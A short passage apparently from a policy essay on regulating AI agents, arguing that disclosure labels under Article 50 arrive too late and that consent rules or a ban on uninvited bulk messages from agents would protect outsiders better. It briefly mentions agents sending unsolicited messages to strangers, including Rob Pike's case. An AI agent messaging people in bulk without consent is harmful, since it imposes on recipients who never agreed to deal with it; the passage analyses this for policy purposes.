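The label also comes too late, because it arrives with the message, as it did in Rob Pike's case. EU law generally requires prior consent for marketing emails, but a thank-you note that sells nothing is probably not marketing. A rule against uninvited bulk messages from agents, whatever their purpose, would deal with this better than a clearer label.

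Disclosure is therefore a sensible minimum for anyone who deals with an agent directly, but it is a poor substitute for consent when an agent speaks for its owner or contacts strangers in bulk. It protects people outside the conversation least. Carla has the right to complain to a regulator about a breach of Article 50, but she has no breach to report if Finn's agent tells both Ben and Dev that it is an AI and whom it works for.
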